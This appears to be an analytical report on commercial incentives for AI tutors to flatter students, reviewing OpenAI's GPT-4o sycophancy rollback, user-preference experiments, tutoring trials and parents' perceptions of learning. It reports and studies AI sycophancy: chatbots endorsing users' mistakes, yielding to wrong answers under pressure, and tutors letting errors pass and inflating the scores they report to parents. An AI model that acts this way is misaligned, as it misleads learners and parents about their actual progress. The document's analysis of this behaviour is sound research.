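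OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies, rating the replies with several reward signals, and making highly rated ones more likely. An update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

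OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the users' approval, and it sided with the users. Unlike the vendor in the invented example, OpenAI had a warning that something was wrong.

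OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was refining its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. A few days later, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try models early.

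These promises address what went wrong, but later models are better evidence of whether they worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still gave way in about 14% of Kasneci and Kasneci's tutoring dialogues.

### Whether companies have a reason to stop

The GPT-4o episode seems to show that AI companies do have an incentive to make their models less sycophantic, which Mishra doubts. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that experts, former executives and users all criticised the flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within four days, even though it had done well in the A/B test. Too much flattery can evidently harm a company's reputation by more than the approval it wins can make up for.

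That reply works best for flattery that people notice. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, dated July to December 2025. Months after the rollback, some people were still complaining that ChatGPT agreed with everything. Others welcomed the affirmation, especially people who were isolated or coping with trauma. The posts don't show how common either reaction is, because these users chose to post and the researchers searched for words related to sycophancy.

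Some people caught the chatbot flattering them by testing it with things they already knew. A startup founder, for example, proposed weak business ideas to see whether it would object. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots. A student who believes that (x + 3)² is x² + 9 can't use the first method, and would need a reason to doubt the chatbot before trying the second. Mishra similarly argues that the students who most need help are the least able to notice when a chatbot is agreeing with their mistakes.

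A tutor that called every answer brilliant would probably embarrass its vendor, as GPT-4o embarrassed OpenAI. But Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment suggests that a tutor that let half the mistakes pass might get very few complaints. Mishra's doubt still seems justified for this less obvious kind of sycophancy.

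## Whether students reward agreement

Usage and renewal figures push a vendor towards sycophancy only if people prefer a tutor that agrees with them. But Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey of what people expect from AI, in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Four recent papers test what people like when they talk to a chatbot. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because the researchers compared their flattering chatbots with different alternatives.

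### Flattery against frankness

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments about quarrels. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which human judges had found the user to be in the wrong. Some then read an AI reply that took the user's side, and the rest read one that agreed with the judges. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

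In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Those who had discussed their own conflict with it came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. They were therefore comparing something like an ordinary chatbot with a franker one, and people preferred the ordinary one.

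*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In the last, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. One chatbot supported their views, one stayed impartial and presented several perspectives, and one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. All three had the same instructions about tone.

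People chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, and neither of the others more than about a quarter of the time. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

Some of the 54.6% may have wanted agreement only when they were right, so this doesn't quite show that people want unearned agreement. The sycophantic chatbot was the only one of the three designed to tell people they were right, and some of them presumably were. A truthful tutor also agrees with a student who expands (x + 3)² correctly.

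People also seem to have liked the sycophantic chatbot for reasons that matter less in tutoring. In another of the five studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the impartial chatbot. The sycophantic one scored 0.73 standard deviations higher for recognising their strengths and 0.54 higher for emotional support. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and could easily have been chance. A student who wants help with algebra mostly needs practical advice, although a nervous student may also want support.

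Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups talked to their assigned chatbot every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with the other chatbots did, so novelty does not explain the preference. They also felt increasingly understood, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

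### More flattery than the default

Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. The objective version was told to put accuracy first, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The other two were sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly enough to put agreement ahead of the facts. Each of 200 people talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, and then rated that version.

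People rated the objective version lower than the default for both satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). They also found it less respectful than the other three versions, despite its instructions. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures.

On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the strongly sycophantic version ended with the right answer only 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 81.9% for the objective version. Without such pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test. A vendor that moved from the default to strong sycophancy would therefore lose most of its tutor's reliability under pressure, with no detectable gain in ratings.

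However, the ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks. The policy questions had no right answers, so participants never had to choose between a pleasant mistake and an unpleasant correction. In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. Those with the objective version, which gave franker feedback, added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

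In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested extra flattery on a larger scale. About 1,500 American adults each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning before making a final decision. In some tasks they first talked to a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, in others to a more sycophantic version, and in the rest to no chatbot.

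About 62% of the considerations the ordinary version raised supported the way participants were leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on the rating scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be chance. They had some reason to choose honestly, because the researchers put the choice into effect for a random 1% of participants.

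The underlying model mattered more than flattery. People were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again when it ran on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o. On these figures, a vendor that wants users to return would do better to pay for a newer model than to add flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but the models released since 2024 showed no significant trend towards more sycophancy. If users rewarded ever more flattery and companies simply followed users' ratings, newer models should be more sycophantic.

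Even sycophantic advice can be useful. Compared with no chatbot, the ordinary version made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with right answers. It also brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that it would push them further apart. The more sycophantic version lost nearly all of that moderating effect. People may therefore like today's default chatbots partly because they are informative.

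### A peak near today's default

These results fit together if satisfaction peaks near the default level of agreeableness, much as it peaks at a moderate level of leniency in the model of split incentives. People would like a chatbot more as it becomes more agreeable up to that point, after which more agreement would add nothing or become slightly irritating. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point".

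| Experiment | Less agreeable than the default | More agreeable than the default |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Lower quality ratings, trust and willingness to return | Not tested |
| Naveed and Fain | Lower satisfaction, trust and respect | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Not tested | Slightly lower usefulness and enjoyment |

The default in the first row is a chatbot adjusted to match commercial models. The table omits the choice among three chatbots because Ibrahim and colleagues did not include an unmodified model. The public complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update also fit the pattern, since that version flattered users well beyond what many would accept.

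If this reading is right, a vendor that wants satisfied users has little reason to add flattery or to remove the flattery that came with the model. Based on Naveed and Fain's tests, replacing the default with the objective version would raise accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points but lower satisfaction by about 0.65 points out of 5, so a purchaser who sees only the satisfaction scores would prefer the default.

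An experiment that varied flattery in many small steps above and below the default could refute this reading. The peak would be higher if ratings kept rising well above the default. Naveed and Fain's results leave some room for this, because people who already rate the default 4.41 out of 5 can't rate a more flattering version much higher. People might also prefer a version slightly firmer than the default, which would mean the peak is lower. The objective version was too far from the default to test that.

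People may also like what they are used to. In that case, the peak would move whenever companies changed their models, and the lack of a trend since 2024 would be weak evidence of what users want. Researchers could check this by testing people who have rarely used a chatbot. They could also follow the same users for a year to see whether the growing sense of being understood in the three-week study turns into demand for more agreement.

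The most useful test for vendors would separate agreement from warmth. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions may have changed both, so they can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or the way the objective version did it. If a warm tutor that corrected every mistake scored as well as the default, vendors could stop flattering students without making them less satisfied.

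The participants in these experiments were mostly adults without a course to pass. They talked with a chatbot about quarrels, policies and small sums of money, and most would never find out whether it had misled them. Compared with these adults, students may want correction more before an exam and less when they just have homework to finish.

### What students rate as helpful

Students' ratings of real tutors are rarer. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,235 pieces of code that students submitted in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. An autograder immediately showed students which tests their code had passed or failed. If the code failed any, an AI tutor running on GPT-4 wrote feedback, which the student could rate. Students rated about 38% of these messages.

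Messages that gave correct and relevant guidance had about 42% higher odds of a good rating than messages that didn't. Messages that identified the student's mistake had about 41% lower odds, after allowing for the other features of the message and for what the student did with it. Niousha and colleagues conclude that students like feedback that helps them with the next step and find feedback less helpful when it only identifies the mistake.

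The result about mistakes is fragile. The tutors identified the mistake in 94% of messages in one year and 98% in the other, so the comparison depends on the few messages in which they missed it. If the rated messages were typical, they missed it in only about a hundred of nearly 3,900. In a simpler analysis that left out what students did next, the effect was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. All the measured features together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

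Students did not rate messages significantly higher for revealing the answer, but a vendor that tuned its tutor on these ratings could still end up rewarding quick repairs. The rating scale partly measured whether the code now worked. Its top option was "helpful, all fixed" and the next was "helpful, not all fixed". Students were also better at applying feedback that gave the answer away, probably because they copied it.

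The study could not test whether students reward a flattering tone, because the automatic marker classed every message as encouraging or neutral. Students would also have found flattery hard to believe, for example if a tutor called a program perfect just after it had failed three tests.

One comparison suggests that students can prefer a stricter tutor. Between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, a course replaced its tutor with one that first looked for the misconception behind a student's error. The new tutor identified more mistakes and gave away fewer answers. Students were more likely to rate its messages as helpful, and they acted on more of its feedback. But the two groups took the course a year apart, so differences between the students or in their experience with AI may explain some of the results.

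Students will also use a demanding tutor heavily when the coursework counts toward their grade. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 309 students in a university cybersecurity course where the exercises made up 80% of the grade. They had an AI tutor instructed to guide them with questions. The students sent it 142,526 messages in a semester, about 460 each, and only 3.5% of these directly asked for a solution.

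These students valued being able to reach the tutor at any time but found it less useful as the material became harder. They may have wanted direct answers at that point, or the tutor may have been unable to help much, since it ran on GPT-4o and had no access to the solutions. They had no chance to compare it with a more agreeable tutor.

### A course chatbot that few students used

The University of Maryland tested its own AI study assistant before deciding whether to offer it to every student. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report the trial in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025, and the researchers randomly chose which instructors' classes got the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

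Final grades were lower in the classes with the chatbot, by 0.37 standard deviations when Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course and by a less certain 0.29 across all courses. Students with access also took part less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

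The chatbot itself probably can't explain a drop of this size. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it just once. If the whole effect came from those who used it, each would have lost about

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5

standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Having access could have changed the courses in other ways, but with so few users, chance differences between the instructors are at least as plausible an explanation.

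The trial provides more evidence about what students ask for. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. The chatbot therefore had few opportunities to correct or flatter them. Most instructors also left it in its default mode, which gives direct answers. Only two were using the mode that guides students towards an answer at the end of the term.

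Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding off on making the chatbot more widely available. Few purchasers run a randomised trial before a launch, and the university's trial at least showed how little students wanted the product. A survey of the students who used it could have missed this.

### Better exam results, unchanged evaluations

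*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that found the opposite effect on learning. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. The researchers helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. They randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools immediately or at least a term later, then compared each class with its own past results.

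The tools ranged from tutors and coaches to simulated business negotiations. Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. The trial measured learning through supervised exams that students took without AI, and measured satisfaction through the universities' usual course evaluations.

| Outcome | Measure | Effect, in standard deviations | Plausible range |
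|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Supervised exams without AI | +0.32 | 0.06 to 0.59 |
| Satisfaction | Course evaluations | −0.11 | −0.31 to 0.10 |
| Engagement | Attendance, homework or online activity | −0.07 | −0.35 to 0.20 |

A gain of 0.32 is large for an educational programme, but course evaluations barely changed, and any change was probably downward. A university that used those evaluations to decide whether to renew the tools would have seen no sign that they had worked. Usage metrics wouldn't have shown it either, because engagement didn't rise.

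A direct survey gave a very different impression. Li and colleagues asked students in classes with the tools what they thought, and about 2,000 of 4,900 replied. For every student who said the AI had made the course worse, 16 said it had improved it. California State University cited similar survey responses as a sign of support for its ChatGPT contract. The tools in Li and colleagues' study had helped, but students might have been just as enthusiastic about tools that hadn't. The course evaluations are more informative because they can be compared with evaluations from classes without the tools.

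Some of the comments suggest that students preparing for exams want to be challenged. About half of those who described what they liked mentioned practice and exam preparation. When asked what to improve, 23% wanted harder and more varied practice questions, and 11% wanted more accurate answers. One student praised a tool for giving hints instead of answers "right away". But only 2% of the comments on what students liked mentioned support for critical thinking.

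The trial had no flattering tool, so it can't show whether students would have rated one more highly. Li and colleagues also excluded classes whose exams didn't reliably prevent students from using AI, a sensible decision but one they made during the study rather than in their original plan. The instructors had volunteered and knew their courses well, so a district that buys one ready-made tutor for every school shouldn't expect the same gain.

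### The feeling of learning

Effective teaching can feel worse, so students may not notice that they are learning more. Deslauriers and colleagues tested this in introductory physics classes at Harvard in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019). They randomly assigned students either to hear a polished lecture or to attempt problems on the same material in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The students then swapped methods for another topic.

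After each class, the students took a test and said how much they felt they had learned. Those who had attempted the problems scored higher but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra mental effort, which students mistook for a sign of poor learning. A smooth lecture also gives beginners few chances to discover what they have misunderstood.

Correction from an AI tutor may have the same effect, and students who judge their learning by how a session felt may then give higher ratings to a tutor that lets mistakes pass. This inference comes from a classroom study, but it is consistent with Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment, in which students rated both chatbots about equally helpful.

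In a later physics course, Deslauriers and colleagues had the instructor explain early on that effective learning often feels harder, and most students said this made them more favourable towards active learning. An AI tutor could give the same explanation before its first correction, at almost no cost to the vendor.

Good teaching doesn't always feel worse to students. Greg Kestin and Kelly Miller, who worked on the 2019 study, later compared ordinary classes with ones in which students learned the core lesson from a custom AI tutor and then brought their questions to class. Students in the AI-supported classes reported more engagement with the course and more motivation to learn, according to Harvard University (2025). Kestin built the tutor from the class materials and gave it specific directions on how to frame its answers. A vendor that designs its tutor with similar care may be able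 to raise both learning and satisfaction.

Course evaluations can penalize good teaching. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied more than 10,000 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses and gives everyone in a course the same exam. Students must then take more advanced courses that build on the core ones, so Carrell and West could see how each professor's students did later.

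Students of professors with better evaluations tended to do better in the course itself but worse in the advanced courses. Less experienced professors tended to produce better immediate results, while more experienced ones tended to produce better later results. Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced professors may have stuck more closely to the exam material, while the others taught for a deeper understanding.

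For a buyer of AI tutors, the immediate exam results are the most worrying finding. A school that distrusted student ratings and judged professors by end-of-course scores instead would still have favoured the wrong ones, because the highly rated professors' students also scored higher. Those students did worse only in the next course, and by then a typical tutoring contract would already have come up for renewal. However, the academy's professors were human, and they may have differed in many ways besides how readily they corrected mistakes.

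## What parents pay for and what they can see

A parent who buys a tutor for one child has a more direct interest in that child's learning than a university administrator does, and will still be there when the next course begins. In the model, then, ρ, the weight a parent gives to learning, should be high. But learning is not very visible to parents, most of whom think their child is doing better than test results suggest.

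### How well parents know their child's level

In a 2023 survey by the American nonprofit Learning Heroes and the polling company Gallup, 88% of parents said their child was at or above grade level in reading and maths. Learning Heroes (2025) contrasts this with the national tests, where only about 30% of eighth-graders are proficient.

The contrast exaggerates the gap because "Proficient" is a demanding standard on these tests, and the government agency that runs them says it does not mean grade level. But in 2024, about a third of eighth-graders scored below even the lower standard, "Basic", in reading, which means many parents must be wrong under any reasonable definition of grade level.

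Parents have recently become a little less optimistic. *Parents Are Beginning to Grasp the Reality of Grade Inflation* (Welborn, 2026) reposts figures from the latest Learning Heroes survey, which compares parents nationally with parents in two places where the nonprofit has run information campaigns. The national figures start in 2022.

| Parents who say their child is at or above grade level | Maths, before | Maths, latest | Reading, before | Reading, latest |
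|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 92% | 83% | 93% | 88% |
| New York City | 94% | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Tarrant County, Texas | 92% | 84% | 96% | 84% |

The campaigns may have helped, but the evidence is mixed. Parents' confidence in their children's maths fell slightly less in Tarrant County than nationally. The national figures are also close to those from early 2021, so some of the fall may be a return to an earlier level. Learning Heroes' *Parents 2026* (2026) reports that parents who know their child is behind are more likely to take action, though attentive parents may be more likely both to know and to act.

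### Why good grades reassure parents

Most parents get their information from school, and most of it is good news. In slides from Learning Heroes (2025), 79% of parents reported that their child received all Bs or better. Suppose that 79 children in a class of 100 have such grades and 30 are proficient. Then at least 49 have good grades without being proficient, so parents can learn little from a B about whether their child is proficient.

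Teachers seem to know this. When asked for the best ways to tell how a child is achieving, they ranked report card grades sixth out of eight, behind their own observations, classroom tests and year-end tests. Parents ranked written or verbal feedback first. That makes sense if the feedback comes from a teacher who knows the child's work, but it could also lead parents to trust a friendly message from a tutoring program.

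A good grade can still reassure parents when their child does badly on tests. In a Learning Heroes (2023) survey, 56% of parents said they would be very or extremely concerned if their child had a B in maths but had scored below grade level on two separate tests, while the other 44% would be less concerned.

Parents can also mistake progress for being at grade level. In a 2023 poll about reading, only 13% of parents thought their child was behind grade level. One explanation in Education Week's *U.S. Parents Think Reading Instruction Is Going OK* (2023) is that "people do see their kids making progress." A child who reads better than last year may still be two years behind, and a parent of one or two children has few others for comparison.

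Parents also disagree about whether schools keep them informed. In a National Parents Union (2026) survey, 78% of parents gave their child's school an A or a B for providing a clear picture of students' level and progress. Narang, in *Schools Think They Do a Good Job Communicating With Families. Parents Disagree*, describes a 2026 study in which parents wanted more regular, personalised updates. ClassDojo, which published that study, benefits from this finding because it makes an app for messages between schools and families. A high grade for clarity also doesn't prove that a school's information is accurate, since a report card full of Bs can be clear and still be wrong about a student's level.

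### A tutor's report to parents

An AI tutor could easily provide the personalised updates that parents want. A weekly message might read, "Great week! Your child studied for 95 minutes, kept up a five-day streak and got 80% of their algebra right." The minutes and the streak measure usage, and the praise takes no effort to produce. Only the 80% looks like a measure of learning, and its accuracy depends on who marked the work.

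Suppose the tutor marks the work itself and records an error only when it corrects one. If e is the share of questions the student really gets wrong and a is the share of errors the tutor lets pass, as in the model, then

reported score = 1 − e(1 − a)

Take a student who answers 50 questions and gets 20 wrong, so that e = 0.4.

| Share of errors the tutor lets pass | Errors recorded | Score the parent sees |
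|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 84% |

The student's work is the same in every row. A parent who trusts the report will think the most lenient tutor taught the most, and may cancel the strict one because their child "only got 60%".

A report that leads parents to mistake leniency for learning is worse than no report, because it in effect makes visibility negative. In the model, the vendor's best choice is to let 60% of errors pass when visibility is 0 and 70% when it is −0.2, with the other numbers unchanged.

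This problem is smaller when something other than the chatbot marks the work, as in Khan Academy's exercises. When a student pastes homework into a chat, there is no such separate check.

A more useful report would show the parent two or three mistakes the student made that week and whether the student later solved a similar problem without help. It would be less pleasant to read than the message about the streak, so whether vendors would send it depends on what parents reward.

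### Which teachers parents ask for

Parents usually say in surveys that they value academic quality, but they give up nothing by saying so and may feel that they ought to. In *What Do Parents Value in Education?*, Jacob and Lefgren (2005) used a better test. They studied a school district in the western United States where parents could ask the principal for a particular elementary school teacher and usually got the one they wanted. They counted these requests over two school years and compared them with two kinds of information about each teacher.

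The first was how much the teacher's students improved on reading and maths tests, after allowing for their earlier scores and backgrounds. The second was a confidential survey in which principals rated their teachers on qualities such as classroom management, being a role model and keeping students satisfied.

On average, parents strongly preferred teachers whom principals rated as good at keeping students satisfied, and placed relatively less value on a teacher's ability to raise test scores. The abstract of the published version, Jacob and Lefgren (2007), emphasizes more strongly that parents also value achievement.

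Parents' preferences differed widely from this average depending on the school. In higher-poverty schools, parents strongly valued achievement and were essentially indifferent to whether a teacher kept students satisfied. In higher-income schools, the reverse was true. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that parents in both may want the same things overall. If a child already reads well, more phonics drilling adds little, so the parent looks for a teacher the child will enjoy, whereas a parent whose child can't yet read is more concerned with getting the child to read.

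Jacob and Lefgren doubt that richer parents just can't see which teachers raise scores, because parents in poorer schools presumably have less access to such information and still picked those teachers out. Requests were also fairly stable from year to year (a correlation of 0.66 in teachers' rankings), so parents were probably responding to something real about the teachers.

Only about 30% of parents made a request, however, and parents at poorer schools made fewer. The data also don't identify individual families, so the difference may be between schools rather than between rich and poor parents. A teacher who keeps students satisfied doesn't necessarily flatter them. Children may like a teacher who is funny, fair or well organised, and some of those teachers surely correct every mistake.

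### What strict marking does

Grading comes closer to the choice between correcting and flattering, because a generous grade is a form of unearned praise. In *Do High Grading Standards Affect Student Performance?*, Figlio and Lucas (2000) followed every third-, fourth- and fifth-grader in a large Florida district for four years. They measured each teacher's strictness by comparing the grades the teacher gave with the same students' results on an outside test. Most children had several teachers over that time, so Figlio and Lucas could compare the same child's progress under strict and lenient graders.

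Children generally learned more with strict graders. High achievers seemed to gain most in relatively weak classes, and low achievers in relatively strong ones. *Making the grade* (Gershenson, Holt and Tyner, 2024) found similar benefits in Algebra I classes between 2006 and 2016. Students of strict graders did better in that course and in later maths courses.

Parents responded to strict grading as well. According to a summary from the Hoover Institution, parents reported spending more time helping a child who had a tough grader with homework than helping a sibling who had a more lenient teacher. Because the comparison is between siblings, it can't simply reflect that some parents are more helpful than others. Parents may have taken a lower grade as a sign that their child needed help. Part of the benefit of strict grading may therefore come from parents' help, and a tutor that reports only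 good news to parents would lose that part.

This doesn't show that parents liked the strict teachers. But NEA News' *Yes, Grade Inflation Is Real. But Is It a Real Problem?* (2026), from the largest American teachers' union, reports that teachers face pressure to keep students and families happy. It also mentions research suggesting that more rigorous grades wouldn't help students learn, so not all the evidence favors strictness.

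Some of the disagreement may come from treating different kinds of leniency as the same. Piedmont Exedra's *There are 2 types of grade inflation* (2026) describes research that distinguishes letting a student narrowly pass from raising everyone's grades. Students who narrowly passed were more likely to stay in school and graduate, with no apparent harm to achievement. When teachers raised the average grade, their students had lower test scores the following year. By analogy, an AI tutor might be right to go easy on a student who is about to give up, but that doesn't justify praising every student's work.

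### Which schools parents choose

Parents choose schools more often than they choose teachers, and the evidence on schools is more divided. Jacob and Lefgren review several earlier studies. In Minneapolis, parents were no more likely to choose schools with high test scores or schools that raised scores most. They preferred schools close to home where their own ethnic group was better represented. Other studies found that families pay more for houses near schools with better scores. In Florida, the state's letter grades for schools affected house prices even when the line between two grades was arbitrary. Parents there evidently responded to a simple public label, whether or not it was informative.

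A school may have high scores because it teaches well or because its students were already doing well. In *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (2020), Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues separated these explanations using the ranked lists of high schools that New York City families submit. Families preferred schools with high-achieving students, and those schools tended to improve students' results. But among schools with similar students, families showed no preference for the more effective ones.

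In *What Is a Good School, and Can Parents Tell?* (2023), by contrast, Beuermann, Jackson and colleagues found that parents in Trinidad and Tobago did choose schools that raised scores on important exams, even after allowing for the quality of the other students. These parents also favoured schools that reduced crime and teenage motherhood and helped students into work. Parents of low-achieving students gave relatively more weight to these wider benefits.

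Parents can sometimes recognise a good school, perhaps because they know families whose children have been through it. An AI tutor that went on sale last year has no such track record. The closest substitute is to judge the tutor by its users, but if keen students from well-off families use it most, their good grades will make it look effective regardless of how much it taught them.

### When parents get accurate information

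In three sets of experiments, researchers gave parents better information and recorded what they did with it. None involved an AI tutor, and two took place in countries much poorer than those where most vendors sell subscriptions.

Rebecca Dizon-Ross studied parents in Malawi for *Parents' Beliefs about Their Children's Academic Ability* (2019). Many misjudged how their children were doing, although the schools already had the information. Poorer parents' beliefs seemed to be less accurate. A randomly chosen group of parents received their children's results in a clear, simple form. They changed their beliefs and chose learning materials closer to each child's actual level.

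The results weren't good for every child, because parents became more likely to keep their higher-performing children in school and less likely to keep the lower-performing ones. This may seem sensible to a family that can afford only so much schooling, but it shows that parents who get bad news won't necessarily respond with more help. A parent who learns from an honest tutor that a child is struggling might pay for more lessons or decide the tutor is a waste of money.

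In a Los Angeles experiment reported in *Parent-Child Information Frictions and Human Capital Investment*, Peter Bergman sent a randomly chosen group of parents messages about their child's missing assignments and grades, information they could act on the same evening. Parents had been overestimating how much effort their children made. The messages partly corrected this, and the children's achievement improved.

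Bergman and Eric Chan later automated the idea in West Virginia, sending parents weekly alerts about missed assignments, low grades and absences. Course failures fell by 28% and class attendance rose by 12%, but state test scores did not change. The gains were in attendance and coursework, which the alerts had covered. If a tutor reports minutes of use to parents, students might similarly spend more time on it because their parents nag them, but learn no more algebra.

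The Pakistani experiment is the most relevant to vendors because it measured how sellers reacted. In *Report Cards* (2017), Andrabi, Das and Khwaja studied villages where families could choose among several public and private schools. In a random half of the villages, parents received their child's test scores and the average scores of every school in the village.

| Outcome in villages with report cards | Effect |
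|---|---|
| Test scores | +0.11 standard deviations |
| Private school fees | −17% |
| Primary school enrolment | +4.5% |

Before the cards, parents couldn't easily check how good a private school was, so it could charge a high fee partly because it looked good. Once parents could compare schools, the weaker private schools had to teach better and the stronger ones had to charge less. The model predicts these changes when visibility rises, and they didn't require parents to care more about learning.

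Unlike a typical tutor's report, the cards gave results from tests run by someone outside the school, and they showed parents how competing schools had done. A dashboard that tracks a child's progress from week to week lets a parent compare the child only with his or her own earlier results, so it doesn't show whether another tutor would have done better or worse.

### What this implies for family subscriptions

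These studies concern teachers and schools, so applying their findings to AI tutors takes some inference. If parents choose tutors as they choose teachers, financially comfortable families whose children are doing well will mostly want a tutor that their child enjoys. These families are also the most able to pay for a subscription. Families with a struggling child should care more about correction if they know the child is struggling, but they are less likely to know when the report card is full of Bs.

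Vendors could serve the two groups with different products, such as a friendly homework companion and a stricter program for catching up. That would work well for families who know which one they need, but parents who wrongly think their child is doing fine would buy the companion.

However, parents who subscribe may be better informed than parents in general, because a bad test result is a common reason to pay for tutoring. If most subscriptions follow a bad result, vendors who sell to parents face more demanding customers than the national surveys suggest. Even these parents might stop worrying too early if the tutor's own reports start to look good.

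The low price could also discourage parents from checking. Khanmigo costs $44 a year. Even if a parent values their time at only $22 an hour, two hours spent reading chats to decide whether it is worth the price are worth as much as the subscription. But the price doesn't reflect the harm of a wrong choice, which could leave a child's algebra mistakes uncorrected for a year.

Surveys of parents' attitudes to AI leave most of this open. In a November 2025 survey of 1,244 parents reported by Education Week (2026), 52% said it was unethical to rely on AI to complete school assignments, while 32% called it innovative and worth encouraging. According to the same article, 41% of parents expected AI to have a positive effect on their child's learning, compared with 58% of teenagers. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) found similar worries about learning among parents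 of older students, who also wanted schools to teach responsible use. Altavena's *‘Very hysterical’* (2026) reports polls in which a majority supported AI tools in class with guardrails, and many parents were thinking of the job market.

Parents who object to AI doing the homework might well pay for a tutor that refuses to do it. But these polls don't measure what parents would pay, or whether they would keep paying for a tutor that made their child grumpier and reported more mistakes. A vendor could find out by randomly sending some subscribers the cheerful weekly message and others a report of their child's actual mistakes, then comparing renewals. If the second group renewed at least as often, vendors would have little commercial reason to hide mistakes from parents.

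## When checking and reputation make truthful feedback pay

A parent who relies on an AI tutor's own reports may never learn that it let mistakes pass. But if the child is preparing for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, an official score will arrive within weeks of the test, and the vendor has no part in the marking. Outside checks like this could make it profitable for vendors to correct students, even without a special contract.

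### Exam courses and homework help

Suppose one company sells an eight-week exam course and another sells help with whatever homework comes up. If the exam course praises wrong algebra, its students will repeat the mistakes in the exam and lose marks. If the homework service does the same, its students may never find out unless a teacher checks every line instead of just recording that the work was handed in.

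An exam makes learning only somewhat more visible. A single score also depends on luck, sleep and what the school taught, so a family can learn little about the course from it. The score also arrives after the family has paid, and most families won't need the course again. The homework service has to win a renewal every month, but its customers get no exam score to judge it by.

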